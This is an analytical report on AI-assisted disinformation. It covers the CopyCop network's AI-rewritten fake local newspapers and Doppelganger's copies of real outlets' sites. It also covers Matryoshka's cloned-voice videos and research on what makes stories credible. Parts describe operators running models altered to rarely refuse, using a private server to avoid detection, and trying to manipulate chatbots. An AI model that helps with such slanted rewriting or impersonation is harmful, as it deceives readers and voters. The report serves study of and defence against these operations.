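None of these experiments tested whether putting a respected outlet's name on a false story makes it more believable. Kreps and colleagues used reports from three outlets, but the text of each report was different, so they could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the writing.

Readers also seem to consider where a story appears and who selected it. Placeres, Quental and colleagues (2022) found that people considered information on Facebook slightly less credible than identical information on news websites. In *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, 48 people read the same six stories but were told different things about who had selected them: news editors, a computer, other readers or themselves. Their perceptions of the stories varied with what they were told. Neither study measured how much a particular newspaper's name adds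 to a story's credibility.

Readers may overlook smaller signs of origin, such as photo credits. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the photographs carried a credit, and some of the AI images carried a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from. Demand for a newsletter isn't the same as belief in a story, but readers who don't notice a credit can't give it much weight when deciding what to believe.

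There is even less evidence on datelines. The New York Times said, in an explanation of its new bylines published by Nieman Lab, that the clearer wording would boost its credibility. But the audience research it cited was about whether readers understood a dateline, not whether one made them believe a story.

The cleanest test of how an outlet's name affects credibility used AI models as readers. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which can read images, on screenshots of news articles under the names of eight outlets. They asked the models whether each outlet was a credible news source and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". In their main model, the New York Times name produced odds of about 550 to 1 for "yes", while the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, produced odds of about 100 to 1 for "no".

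The researchers also wrote two versions of each article, one well sourced and one with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's name affected the main model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the choice of version did. A web address alone had a similar effect, but a byline or an authority cited in the text had very little. The name had more effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models.

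The wording of the question may explain much of this result. The models had to say whether they were looking at "a credible, trustworthy news source", which is a question about the outlet more than the story, so it was reasonable for a model to rely on the name. The researchers did not test people, who might respond differently, but showing the same article under different names would work equally well with human readers.

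### How to measure the effect of house style

No study described here varies the dateline or house style of a false story while keeping its claim the same, and none does so for the outlet's name with human readers. The idea that a particular outlet's house style makes a false story more believable is therefore an inference from evidence that readers trust sober headlines and quoted sources, which are common to news writing in general. Few readers are likely to know how Reuters writes numbers or job titles, so its house style could well add almost no believability beyond what general news style provides.

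An experiment could measure this with a set of plausible local events, such as a burst water main that closes a school. Half would be real and half invented. Writers would prepare each story in three styles: a plain account, general news register, and the house style of a particular outlet. All three would contain the same facts and be about the same length. Software would then randomly add or leave out each of the following:

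- a dateline
- an attribution, either to a named official or to unnamed experts
- an outlet's name, which could be the one whose style the writers had copied, another real outlet or an invented one

Each reader would see an event only once, in one random combination. Readers would say whether they believed the event had happened and, separately, whether they thought a person or a machine had written the story. When no name appeared, they would also guess the outlet. If they could not, the style would not be bringing that outlet's reputation to mind. The researchers would not warn readers about fakes beforehand, but would tell them afterwards which stories were false. They could then estimate each feature's effect with a model such as:

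belief = style + outlet + dateline + attribution + (style × outlet) + event + reader

The style term measures the effect of the writing alone, and the style × outlet term measures whether the outlet's name has more effect when the style matches it. Researchers could also estimate each term separately for true and false stories to see whether a feature makes people more gullible or more trusting of news in general.

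The experiment would have to be large. Song and colleagues' test of quotations had about 600 ratings per version, and its margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for individual ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 points, researchers would need about 1,200 ratings per version. If house style had half that effect, they would need about 4,700 ratings per style, or roughly 1,800 people reading eight stories each. Estimating the effect separately for true and false stories would take about twice as many people, and estimating the combined effect of style and name would take even more.

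If house style made no difference to belief when a story carried no outlet's name, but increased belief when it carried the matching outlet's name, it would mainly help a fabricator impersonate outlets more convincingly.

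## The Dougan network: AI-rewritten articles on invented local newspapers

Propagandists were publishing AI-written news by 2023. The best-documented case is a network of websites that researchers and governments link to John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who has lived in Moscow since 2016. Most of the sites pose as local newspapers that never existed, so they can't exploit a real outlet's reputation and depend on looking like ordinary news sites.

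NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* that Dougan fled the United States after an investigation into hacking and extortion. Microsoft calls the Russian influence operation he belongs to Storm-1516, according to NewsGuard's *Russian Propagandist Turns His Sights to German Election*. The security company Recorded Future calls his network CopyCop and treats the two names as equivalent. Storm-1516 also produces fake videos and relies on influencers to spread them, so using "CopyCop" only for the websites is clearer.

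### From one site to hundreds

The network's first prominent site was DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet and took its later form in June 2021. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a site with a professional off-the-shelf design, invented journalists and constantly updated content. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, where several of the paper's authors work, revealed that the site was part of a Russian operation. Within months, similar sites appeared under the names of other American cities. Wack and colleagues cite Recorded Future's first report on CopyCop, from May 2024, as evidence that these sites also used AI.

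NewsGuard had found 167 sites by the time it published its profile of Dougan. In January 2025 NewsGuard and the German investigative outlet Correctiv linked him to 102 more sites spreading false stories before Germany's federal election, according to Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025). Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts 94 sites aimed at that election and at least 200 other new ones. These 200 include 141 posing as French media outlets and 35 for American readers, which were all registered on the same day in January. The company puts the year's total at over 300, although its two figures add up to 294.

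A few of the sites used the names of real outlets, such as the broadcaster France Télévisions, but almost all the others were invented. Some posed as political parties or fact-checkers instead of newspapers.

### Many real stories and a few invented ones

Most articles on the sites are real news stories from other outlets that an AI model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. A few are fabricated stories with a particular target, such as a politician accused of corruption. Correctiv, in a report republished by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), says that Dougan allegedly sets up the sites and fills them with rewritten articles, and that the custom-made stories come later. Recorded Future thinks that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute, probably prepares the fabrications, with Dougan responsible for some of them.

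The operators register web addresses in batches. A new site publishes rewritten news, or nothing at all, until they need it for a fabricated story. The story often comes with a fake video, such as an interview with a supposed whistleblower, and influencers on X and Telegram share the story. In one case the campaign attributed a video about Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate, to an invented local outlet in San Francisco. Someone who visits such a site to check a story finds what looks like a working newspaper, and many of its other articles describe real events.

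Wack and colleagues think the copied news on DCWeekly served mainly as a backdrop of this kind. This is plausible, since people tend to judge a site by its appearance. But the researchers did not test whether a fabricated story becomes more believable when real ones surround it.

These sites are often carelessly disguised. Recorded Future found that the 35 American sites were designed to look like local news portals but mostly covered national and international news, with a strong emphasis on Russia and Ukraine. Several sites in another group still had "The World Times", the placeholder name from their design template, at the top of the page. A site posing as a Toronto newspaper published false material about the German politician Friedrich Merz. Readers who are unsure about an unfamiliar local paper can check whether it covers local news, such as council meetings or school closures, and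 whether other outlets in the area have mentioned it.

### The notes a model left behind

Until September 2023, DCWeekly copied its articles from other outlets, mostly RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. The operators sometimes replaced the name of the source with their own. From 20 September, the stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles that other outlets, often Fox News or Russian state outlets, had published that day, but the sentences were reworded, so searching for them no longer found a match.

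One article from that first day included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News. Model output is often wrong about which version produced it, so this is better evidence that the operators used an OpenAI model than that they used GPT-3 specifically.

A small number of later articles contained the model's notes on its instructions. According to one note, the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and American politicians. According to another, the text favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and showed Democrats in a negative light. The operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite. A Fox News report about alleged abuses by the American tax authority and a story about a threat to police officers both scored 75.

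Such notes, which nobody removed before publication, are the clearest sign of AI use that an ordinary reader is likely to see. They also describe the slant openly, which shows that the model followed instructions to slant the news.

### What changed at DCWeekly

Wack and colleagues copied the site's archive before the BBC exposed it. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the site before and after 20 September.

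After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose that baseline because the site had slowed down considerably in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at the date of the switch, and found a significant one. This method usually depends most on the weeks closest to the switch, including the unusually quiet ones before it, so 2.4 is probably the more reliable estimate.

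Copying articles takes even less work than rewriting them, so the reason rewriting would increase output isn't obvious. One possible explanation, based on the scores, is that AI also helped choose the stories. The operators may have automated most of the process at the same time.

To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each one. The researchers then calculated the entropy of every article:

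H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article about a single topic scores 0 and one split evenly among all 28 scores 3.3. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch, and the researchers concluded that the site was covering more diverse topics.

This measure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it describes the mix of topics within each article. A site that published one story only about crime and another only about football would score 0, however many subjects it covered. The averages correspond to about 1.3 equally weighted topics per article before the switch and 1.6 after it. So individual articles became somewhat more mixed, which might reflect a wider range of subjects or just the way the model wrote.

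A second analysis gives more direct evidence that the subjects changed. The researchers used a language model to score each article on statements such as "The text mentions guns", where a score of 1 meant complete confidence that the statement was true.

| Statement about the article | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| It mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
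| It is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| It is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October may explain some of this. But when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, the increases for guns and crime were still sizeable. The change of sources is another possible explanation, since a site that rewrites Fox News will tend to cover the same subjects.

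The new sources may be the most important change that AI made possible. A site that copies articles word for word has to find outlets that already share its slant. With a language model, DCWeekly could take a story from a mainstream outlet and add the slant, or translate one from Russian. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in topics may have been an unintended result of adopting AI rather than a deliberate strategy.

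### Whether readers noticed a difference

The researchers also surveyed American adults to test whether quality had fallen as output grew. They recruited 892 people and kept 880 after excluding those who rushed or failed an attention check. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and reproduced them as they had appeared on DCWeekly. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

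Both the copied and the AI-rewritten articles substantially increased agreement with their claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). This implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so AI is unlikely to have made much difference to credibility. Participants were no less willing to share the AI-rewritten articles than the copied ones.

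People had written the copied articles for other outlets, so the result is consistent with the finding by Goldstein and colleagues that GPT-3 roughly matched human propaganda. The survey mostly tested these copied articles and provides little evidence about the network's fabrications. DCWeekly published only a dozen or so invented narratives among its thousands of articles, so a random sample of 20 would probably have missed them.

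### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

A before-and-after comparison can show that DCWeekly changed when it began to use AI, but to show that AI caused the change, researchers also have to rule out other events from about the same time. The site's operators changed their sources on the day they adopted AI, and war broke out in Israel 17 days later. The slowdown over the summer could mean that they were preparing a relaunch, perhaps with more money or staff. Wack and colleagues say they cannot exclude internal changes of this kind.

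AI would be a more convincing explanation for the increase at DCWeekly if output had stayed level through the autumn at a similar propaganda site that still copied articles by hand.

The survey found that DCWeekly's articles from the AI period were about as persuasive as its earlier ones. Differences between the two groups of readers are unlikely to explain this result, but the survey can't isolate the effect of the AI rewriting because the articles came from different months and different sources.

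### From a company's model to a private server

DCWeekly used an American company's model, but by 2025 CopyCop was probably writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, according to Recorded Future. Both were small versions, with 8 billion parameters, that had been altered to rarely or never refuse a request. In March 2025 a web address that Recorded Future ties to Dougan also displayed a login page for software that lets people chat with models running on their own computers.

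The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for trying to interfere in the 2024 presidential election. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* reports that, according to the Treasury, the Center had built a server for AI tools and content to keep foreign web hosts from detecting its work. NewsGuard cites a Washington Post finding that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had financed a dedicated AI server, and that the Center's head, Valery Korovin, coordinated it.

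Since the network moved to a private server, only its operators can see its AI requests. An AI company could notice an account on its own service that rewrites hundreds of political articles a day and close it, but new rules at OpenAI or Google would have no effect on the private server.

A small model can be good enough for this work because the source article already contains the facts, names and quotations, and the model only has to rephrase them and add a slant. In the experiments with GPT-2, the largest version also brought little or no gain in credibility, although those models had to write most of the story themselves.

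The evidence doesn't show that refusals drove the network to other models, so this case doesn't support the argument that refusals merely push misuse elsewhere. The notes on DCWeekly show that a commercial model complied. Its safeguards were unlikely to block the requests, since ordinary commentators also ask for political rewrites of published news. The Treasury's explanation also concerned detection by web hosts, not refusals by a model.

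Investigators still have methods that work regardless of who runs the model. Recorded Future connected many of the sites through shared servers and found 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators had used to register groups of French sites.

### The files leaked in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a column by Justin Ling in the Toronto Star, identifies the hackers as a pro-Ukrainian group called BORSCHT. Correctiv and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen the files in advance.

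*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) explains how Correctiv checked the files. An anonymous source provided chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data, and said that the collection was incomplete. Correctiv tested samples and compared them with other data where it could. One person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in the files. Ling also found messages in the files from more than three years of correspondence with Dougan. These checks make a wholesale forgery unlikely, but they don't verify every document, and Dougan's opponents chose what to release.

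#### Money

Dougan's work for the Center goes back to 2021. The files contain payment receipts, starting in 2022, from Yuri Khoroshevsky, who worked there. Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German summary and assessment of Correctiv's story, reports that one from August 2022 was for 108,000 roubles "for August and the equipment". *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that Khoroshevsky regularly sent receipts in 2022 and 2023 for running Dougan's fake websites.

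*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), The Insider's account of the files, describes Khoroshevsky as an officer of the GRU's Unit 29155 who worked undercover at the Center. Faktenfackel traces that claim to the Washington Post's 2024 reporting on European intelligence documents and points out that the files themselves do not prove it. The files are therefore better evidence that the Center paid Dougan than that the GRU did.

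In 2025 Dougan complained about a budget of around $3,000 a month, which shows how little money it takes to run such a network.

Dougan told Correctiv that he works for the Center as an "adviser". He denied receiving money to run DCWeekly and said he had never accepted money from anybody called Yuri. Faktenfackel calls this denial strikingly narrow, because it doesn't rule out payments from the Center or through other people. Dougan also told Correctiv that he would gladly take money from the GRU if it offered him any. NewsGuard had earlier quoted him as saying that he did not work for the Russian government, which he considered "rather useless for anything".

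#### The publishing program

The files include a simulation of a program that Dougan developed to publish AI-written articles in bulk. Faktenfackel reports that it filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles, and Ling reports 45 sites and more than 20,000 articles. Some sites posed as American local media, and others published in French, Ukrainian or Swahili. Recorded Future had found CopyCop sites in Ukrainian and Swahili a year earlier, so the leak supports its attribution of those sites to Dougan.

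The program stored instructions for the AI models to rewrite news as a "pro-Russian journalist" would and to make the text sound as if a person had written it.

The sites averaged about 450 articles each, by Ling's figures, whereas DCWeekly published nearly 23,000 in eight months of 2023. If the figures are complete, the network had gone from one very active site to many less active ones. That would make it harder to shut down, since losing any one site would matter less.

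#### Germany, and Dougan's overseers

The program's list contains no German sites, which complicates the claim that Dougan interfered in Germany's 2025 election. In November 2024 a contact saved as "Vlad FSB" suggested working on other countries, including Germany, where the contact said it was possible to help "pro-Russian forces" in the coming election. The FSB is Russia's main security service, and The Insider has identified the contact as one of its officers. In January 2025 NewsGuard and Correctiv linked the 102 German-language sites to Dougan. But the files contain no concrete evidence that he worked on them, and he denies any part in election interference.

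Correctiv still thinks the campaign resembles his work, and the German government attributes it to the Center. The files are incomplete, so the lack of evidence in them doesn't clear him. The timing of the message is suggestive, but the message shows only what his contact proposed.

Other messages show that Khoroshevsky asked Dougan in May 2022 to post links to two stories about supposed American biological laboratories. Lyndell reports that Dougan did so immediately. Bernhard describes Dougan as part of a team that Korovin called together in Moscow every few weeks.

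The relationship deteriorated, and by March 2026 Dougan was furious about Russia's restrictions on Telegram and talked of turning the public against the regulator responsible. Korovin told him it was not worth moving to Russia "just to end up in prison". According to Raw Story, Dougan still recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler in June, but got the date wrong. Lyndell portrays him by then as short of money, largely forgotten, and still trying to sell his services to officials who had tired of him. NewsGuard reported in November 2026 that he had begun making propaganda sites for Chinese interests that February, while still living in Russia.

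Dougan thus had a reason to make the network look impressive. According to a slide from a presentation he prepared in November 2024, 181 sites were launched that May. Sites are easy to create and count, so their number may partly reflect what he wanted to show the people who paid him.

### How many people the stories reached

Most of the sites probably had few readers. By September 2025, only 6 of the 35 new American sites had published one of the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. Recorded Future found no references anywhere to another site, which posed as a French royalist party. A new site that nobody links to is unlikely to attract many people, though these findings don't measure traffic directly.

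Some of the fabrications spread much further. DCWeekly helped circulate a false story that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it, according to Wack and colleagues.

The Storm-1516 team claims even larger audiences in its internal reports. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, describes two of these reports, which an official in Russia's Presidential Administration had shared. One was about a story claiming that the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a mansion in Marseille, and the other was about corruption accusations against Zelensky. According to the reports, 17 to 19 "counterparties" spread the stories, and their posts alone brought millions of views.

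The team had an interest in reporting success, so its figures may be inflated. NewsGuard counted 17 million views on X for the campaign against Moldova's 2025 election, which at least suggests that totals in the millions are realistic. But a view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. The person may have scrolled past it or disbelieved it, and one person can account for several views.

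Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks, mainly because its stories regularly attract high engagement from real users. Its sites were nearly empty, but readers mostly found the successful stories through influencers' posts, which needed the sites only for a page to cite as a source.

The sites with few human readers may still have reached people through AI chatbots. Raw Story cites a NewsGuard finding that the leaked files exposed Dougan's attempts to manipulate chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web could find a fabricated story on one of these sites and repeat it to people who have never heard of the paper. The number of sites and articles doesn't show how often this happens.

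AI-written text therefore seems to have contributed most to the least-read part of the network, where it let a small operation fill hundreds of sites with plausible news. The stories that reached a mass audience were devised by people for particular targets, and they spread because people with large followings shared them.

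## False reports published under the names of real news outlets

Dougan's invented newspapers had no reputation to exploit, but other Russian campaigns use the names of outlets readers already know, such as Le Monde, Fox News and Euronews. They copy the outlet's logo, buy a web address close to the real one and sometimes add the name or voice of a real reporter. These campaigns began before most people had used a chatbot, and much of the deception still depends more on copied branding than on AI-written prose.

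### Doppelganger's copied websites

Doppelganger is a campaign that copies the websites of established news organisations and publishes pro-Russian articles on the copies. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a Brussels non-profit that studies disinformation, and the digital forensics group Qurium described it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The copied outlets have included Le Monde, the Guardian, Der Spiegel, Fox News and the Italian news agency Ansa, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub*.

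The operators start by choosing a web address that resembles the real outlet's. Fox News owns foxnews.com, but someone else can buy the same name with a different ending. Doppelganger used foxnews.in, with India's ending, and washingtonpost.pm, with the ending of Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French territory off Canada. American hoax sites had already used addresses such as usatoday.com.co in the 2010s.

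Next, the operators copy the page design, including links to genuine articles. These links lead to the real outlet's site, which makes the fake page more convincing. The operators then add a false article, often under a real reporter's name.

EU DisinfoLab found that the same actor ran the look-alike addresses and had bought some of them through a Russian registrar. Computers with Russian settings produced the campaign's fake videos, and one was set to a time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which covers part of Siberia but also China. The investigators did not name a culprit and could not rule out that somebody was posing as Russian.

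The US Justice Department published stronger evidence two years later, on 4 September 2024, in a 277-page affidavit that quoted internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company. The tools listed for one of the company's projects, "International Conflict Incitement", included "media mirror outlets" and "fakes".

### A false Fox News article

*Doppelganger*, a case study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes an article that foxnews.in published in August 2023 under the name of Rebecca Rosenberg, a Fox News reporter. The article, headlined "U.S. Is Turning into a Giant Pyramid Scheme", put the national debt at more than $33 trillion and said the country was "closer to the worst disaster in U.S. history". The debt was close to that figure, so the article exaggerated a real concern rather than inventing an event.

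A second article appeared under Rosenberg's name the same day and argued that the United States should "trade Ukraine for security". It began with "It is believed" and called the war "too expensive to entrust exclusively to the military".

Neither article reads much like news. The headlines give opinions, and the claim introduced by "it is believed" has no source. The page looked like Fox News, but the operators made little attempt to match its writing. The byline was more useful to them than an invented one would have been, because a suspicious reader who looked up Rosenberg would have found a real Fox News reporter and might have stopped checking.

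The fake Washington Post used the name of Loveday Morris, a real Post reporter, for articles on American hunger, Yemen, immigration and nuclear weapons. One predicted that the Democrats would resort to "large-scale fraud" to win the 2024 election. A regular Post reader might have wondered why one reporter was writing partisan essays on so many subjects, but someone who followed a link to a single article would not have seen the pattern. The page also automatically displayed headlines from the real Post, so the article about election fraud appeared beside a link to a genuine story about Russian influence operations.

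### The domain seizures of 2024

The Justice Department seized these addresses in September 2024, partly on trademark grounds. According to the affidavit, the addresses infringed the outlets' trademarks because they were "likely to confuse, mislead, or deceive viewers" into thinking they were on the legitimate sites.

This argument concerns the name and design, so the department did not have to prove that any article was false. That is an advantage in the United States, where the Constitution protects much false political speech. An accurate article on washingtonpost.pm would also have infringed the trademark.

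The same reasoning can't be used against outlets that never existed. Doppelganger also ran several of these, including MyPride for LGBTQ+ Americans, Holy Land Herald for Jewish Americans and Cropmarket Chronicles, which claimed to cover farming in Texas but mostly published partisan politics. The department seized such sites too, but it also relied on money-laundering law, which applies regardless of whose name a site uses.

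Losing a web address is a limited setback for the network. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026*, a security company's analysis, found that after a seizure the network's central site reappears under the same name with a different ending. But Doppelganger has slowed sharply since 2024, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), an article on a technology news site. The seizures may have contributed to the slowdown, and so may the publication of internal plans from the company behind Doppelganger.

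### Short videos and cloned voices

The most prolific campaign now works mainly through short videos on social media. Researchers call it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, or Operation Overload, and Microsoft calls it Storm-1679. A typical video presents a false claim with a broadcaster's logo and graphics, sometimes in the cloned voice of a real person. *Stolen voices*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, examined 135 items from the first three months of 2025. They impersonated more than 80 organisations, and the campaign is known for posing as academics and police forces as well as news outlets.

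A video like this doesn't need a website, because people watch it in a feed, where there is no web address to check. It is also too short for much sourcing, so it has to rely on the logo for most of its credibility.

Euronews, the European broadcaster, has been a frequent target. In January 2026 it reported that fake videos had used cloned voices of its reporters. One blamed a Ukrainian refugee for a fire in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana, using a photograph of a 2019 explosion in Poland. In July a fake edition of its programme *Europe Today* claimed that $11 million had gone to President Zelensky's parents. That video drew millions of views, and a Ukrainian government centre attributed it to Matryoshka.

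The campaign also sends its fakes to the people most likely to expose them. The Finnish software company CheckFirst and the London non-profit Reset Tech have recorded over 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers since September 2024, according to *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst's summary of their joint report. EU DisinfoLab presented earlier research showing that fake accounts on X had targeted more than 800 organisations. The operators often tell one false story through several kinds of content, a tactic the researchers call "content amalgamation". A journalist who receives a video and then finds a matching image and several posts may think the story has independent support, or at least that it is spreading fast enough to need a response. ISD thinks the operators probably want to distract researchers from other investigations.

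Check First and Reset Tech found 230 separate items from the year to June 2024 and 587 from the next eight months they covered, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 73. The researchers attribute the increase to free consumer AI tools, which the operators used for most of the new items. The tools made it easy to produce several versions of a story in different languages. Because the campaign used videos and pictures, AI probably helped more with voices, images and translation than with long articles.

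### NewsGuard's count of 906 false reports

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, published in September 2026, gives the largest count. It found at least 906 false reports published under the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026. NewsGuard attributed them to Doppelganger, Matryoshka and Storm-1516. Storm-1516 copies real outlets as well as using Dougan's invented ones. The count includes any false report that carried a real outlet's name, whether or not AI helped to make it.

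Euronews was impersonated most often, 82 times, followed by Libération with 39, the French broadcaster BFM with 35, France 24 with 34 and the BBC with 30. Smaller outlets such as the Yorkshire Post were also impersonated. Eight of the 15 most impersonated outlets were French, according to Boursorama's *Euronews, Libération, AFP* (2026). France elects a president in 2027, and Observador's *Fakenews. Aumentam reportagens falsas nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026) puts the number of false reports about that election at 85 by late September.

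The trend is much less certain than the total. NewsGuard counted 44 false reports from January to June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026. It first presented this as a rise of 850%, but later removed the figure from its headline and added a note that its 2025 searches "were not as rigorous as they have been in 2026".

ISD's research suggests that the earlier searches missed a lot. Its sample for the first quarter of 2025 contained 135 items from Matryoshka alone, three times as many as NewsGuard found from three campaigns in six months. Some of ISD's items impersonated universities or police forces, which NewsGuard would not have counted, but that may not explain such a large gap.

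Even the 2026 figure of 906 is probably too low. Novaknown reports that Matryoshka posts about a dozen fake videos a day, which would come to more than 2,000 in half a year, though some will be repeats or won't use an outlet's name.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells reliability ratings for news sites and a service that monitors misinformation about brands. It was also impersonated in 25 of the false reports. However, other groups, including Viginum, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, had independently identified most of the individual cases that Novaknown describes.

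Viginum has linked Storm-1516 to at least 205 operations in France and other European countries since August 2023, according to InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), which cites Le Figaro. This figure can't be used to check NewsGuard's total, because one operation can include several false reports under real outlets' names or none.

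### What AI added

Most parts of an impersonation can be made without AI.

| Part of the false report | How operators can make it | Is AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike web address | Buy it from a registrar | No |
| Logo and page design | Copy them from the real outlet | No |
| Reporter's byline | Type the name | No |
| Article | Write it, or ask a model to write or translate it | No, but AI saves work |
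| Invented picture | Edit a photograph, or use an image generator | No, but AI saves work |
| Reporter's voice | Clone it from recordings | Yes, unless somebody can mimic the reporter |

DFRLab identifies only one AI-made element on the fake Washington Post site, a picture of Joe Biden losing a race to Donald Trump. AI may also have helped with some of the text, since OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people linked to Doppelganger had used its models to translate and edit articles. The fake Fox News articles did not follow the basic conventions of a news report, let alone Fox News's house style.

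Chine Labbé of NewsGuard told France 24 that setting up a fake news site with AI "costs nothing". Copying a site was already cheap, and AI has done more to reduce the cost of filling it with articles and translating them. A translated false story can spread across borders within hours. In September 2026 DFRLab described a fake Politico story that blamed Europe for Russia's ban on Armenian tomatoes. Coordinated accounts helped the claim reach eighteen languages in 29 hours, but fast translation alone doesn't prove that AI was involved.

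Image generators can now also copy a news outlet's branding. In March 2025 the Kyiv Post reported on a fake Economist cover with a warning of an "apocalypse" over American military support for Ukraine. By December 2026 ChatGPT's new image generator was readily producing fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*. These requests should be easier for safeguards to detect than requests for plain news text, because the user has to name the newspaper or describe its front page.

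### What the outlets did

Outlets usually respond by denying that they published the story. In April 2026 a fake Le Point story claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers evacuated to France had deserted and joined gangs. The magazine said it "never published such a report". A Le Monde journalist whose name appeared on a fake page at lemonde.com.co said, "I have absolutely nothing to do with this content."

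Euronews reports on the fakes itself. Its programme The Cube also covers the wider problem, as in *Ukraine warns of fake government and media sites tied to Russia* (2026). But people who saw a false clip on Telegram may not follow the real broadcaster.

Outlets can also ask platforms to remove the fakes, with mixed results. On 1 August 2025, videos appeared under NewsGuard's name making false claims, including that its editors had taken $150,000 to publish a report about Moldova. According to NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target*, the company complained to X and Bluesky that day. It found 41 posts on X and 10 on Bluesky. By the time it published its account, Bluesky had removed seven and X had removed none.

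ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* reports better moderation by X, which removed 73% of the campaign's posts in ISD's samples from the second quarter of 2025, compared with 20% from the first. Both findings can be right, because NewsGuard checked one set of videos soon after they appeared, and X may remove posts later. Removing a video late is of limited use if most people have already seen it.

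Readers can check these fakes more easily than stories from an invented local paper, because they can look for the story on the real outlet's website or app. Typing in the address or opening the app is safer than following a link in the post, which may lead to a fake copy of the site. Digitally signed articles could make this check automatic.

In November 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a supposed interview in which five illegal migrants said that allies of the politician Raphaël Glucksmann had ordered them to riot. It traced the interview to a fake copy of Frontières, a right-wing French website that writes a lot about immigration. Frontières' regular readers might have found the story plausible. A fabricator can benefit from imitating an outlet that suits the claim, even if a more famous one is available.

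### Whether people believed the reports

Most of the evidence is about how many people saw the reports, not how many believed them. NewsGuard (2026) found that 34 false claims by Storm-1516 about France and Germany drew 274 million views on X between January 2025 and February 2026, an average of about 8 million per claim. Some of these claims did not use a real outlet's name.

Other findings suggest that many of these operations have little effect. ISD concluded that removals had limited Overload's reach and impact, and called its influence underwhelming. In July 2026, a Storm-1516 campaign spread false stories about the health of French presidential candidate Édouard Philippe. French security sources told Le Figaro that the stories had not spread widely and were fairly easy to refute.

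EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe in September 2026. They included misleading posts about immigrant women queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam and AI-made content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. EDMO attributes none of the five to an outlet impersonator. This suggests that a false story can circulate widely without a newspaper's name, though some of the individual posts may have imitated a news outlet.

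Researchers lack a comparison of the same false video with and without the outlet's logo, so they can't tell whether the logo persuaded people or whether those who shared a clip about Ukrainian corruption already agreed with it.

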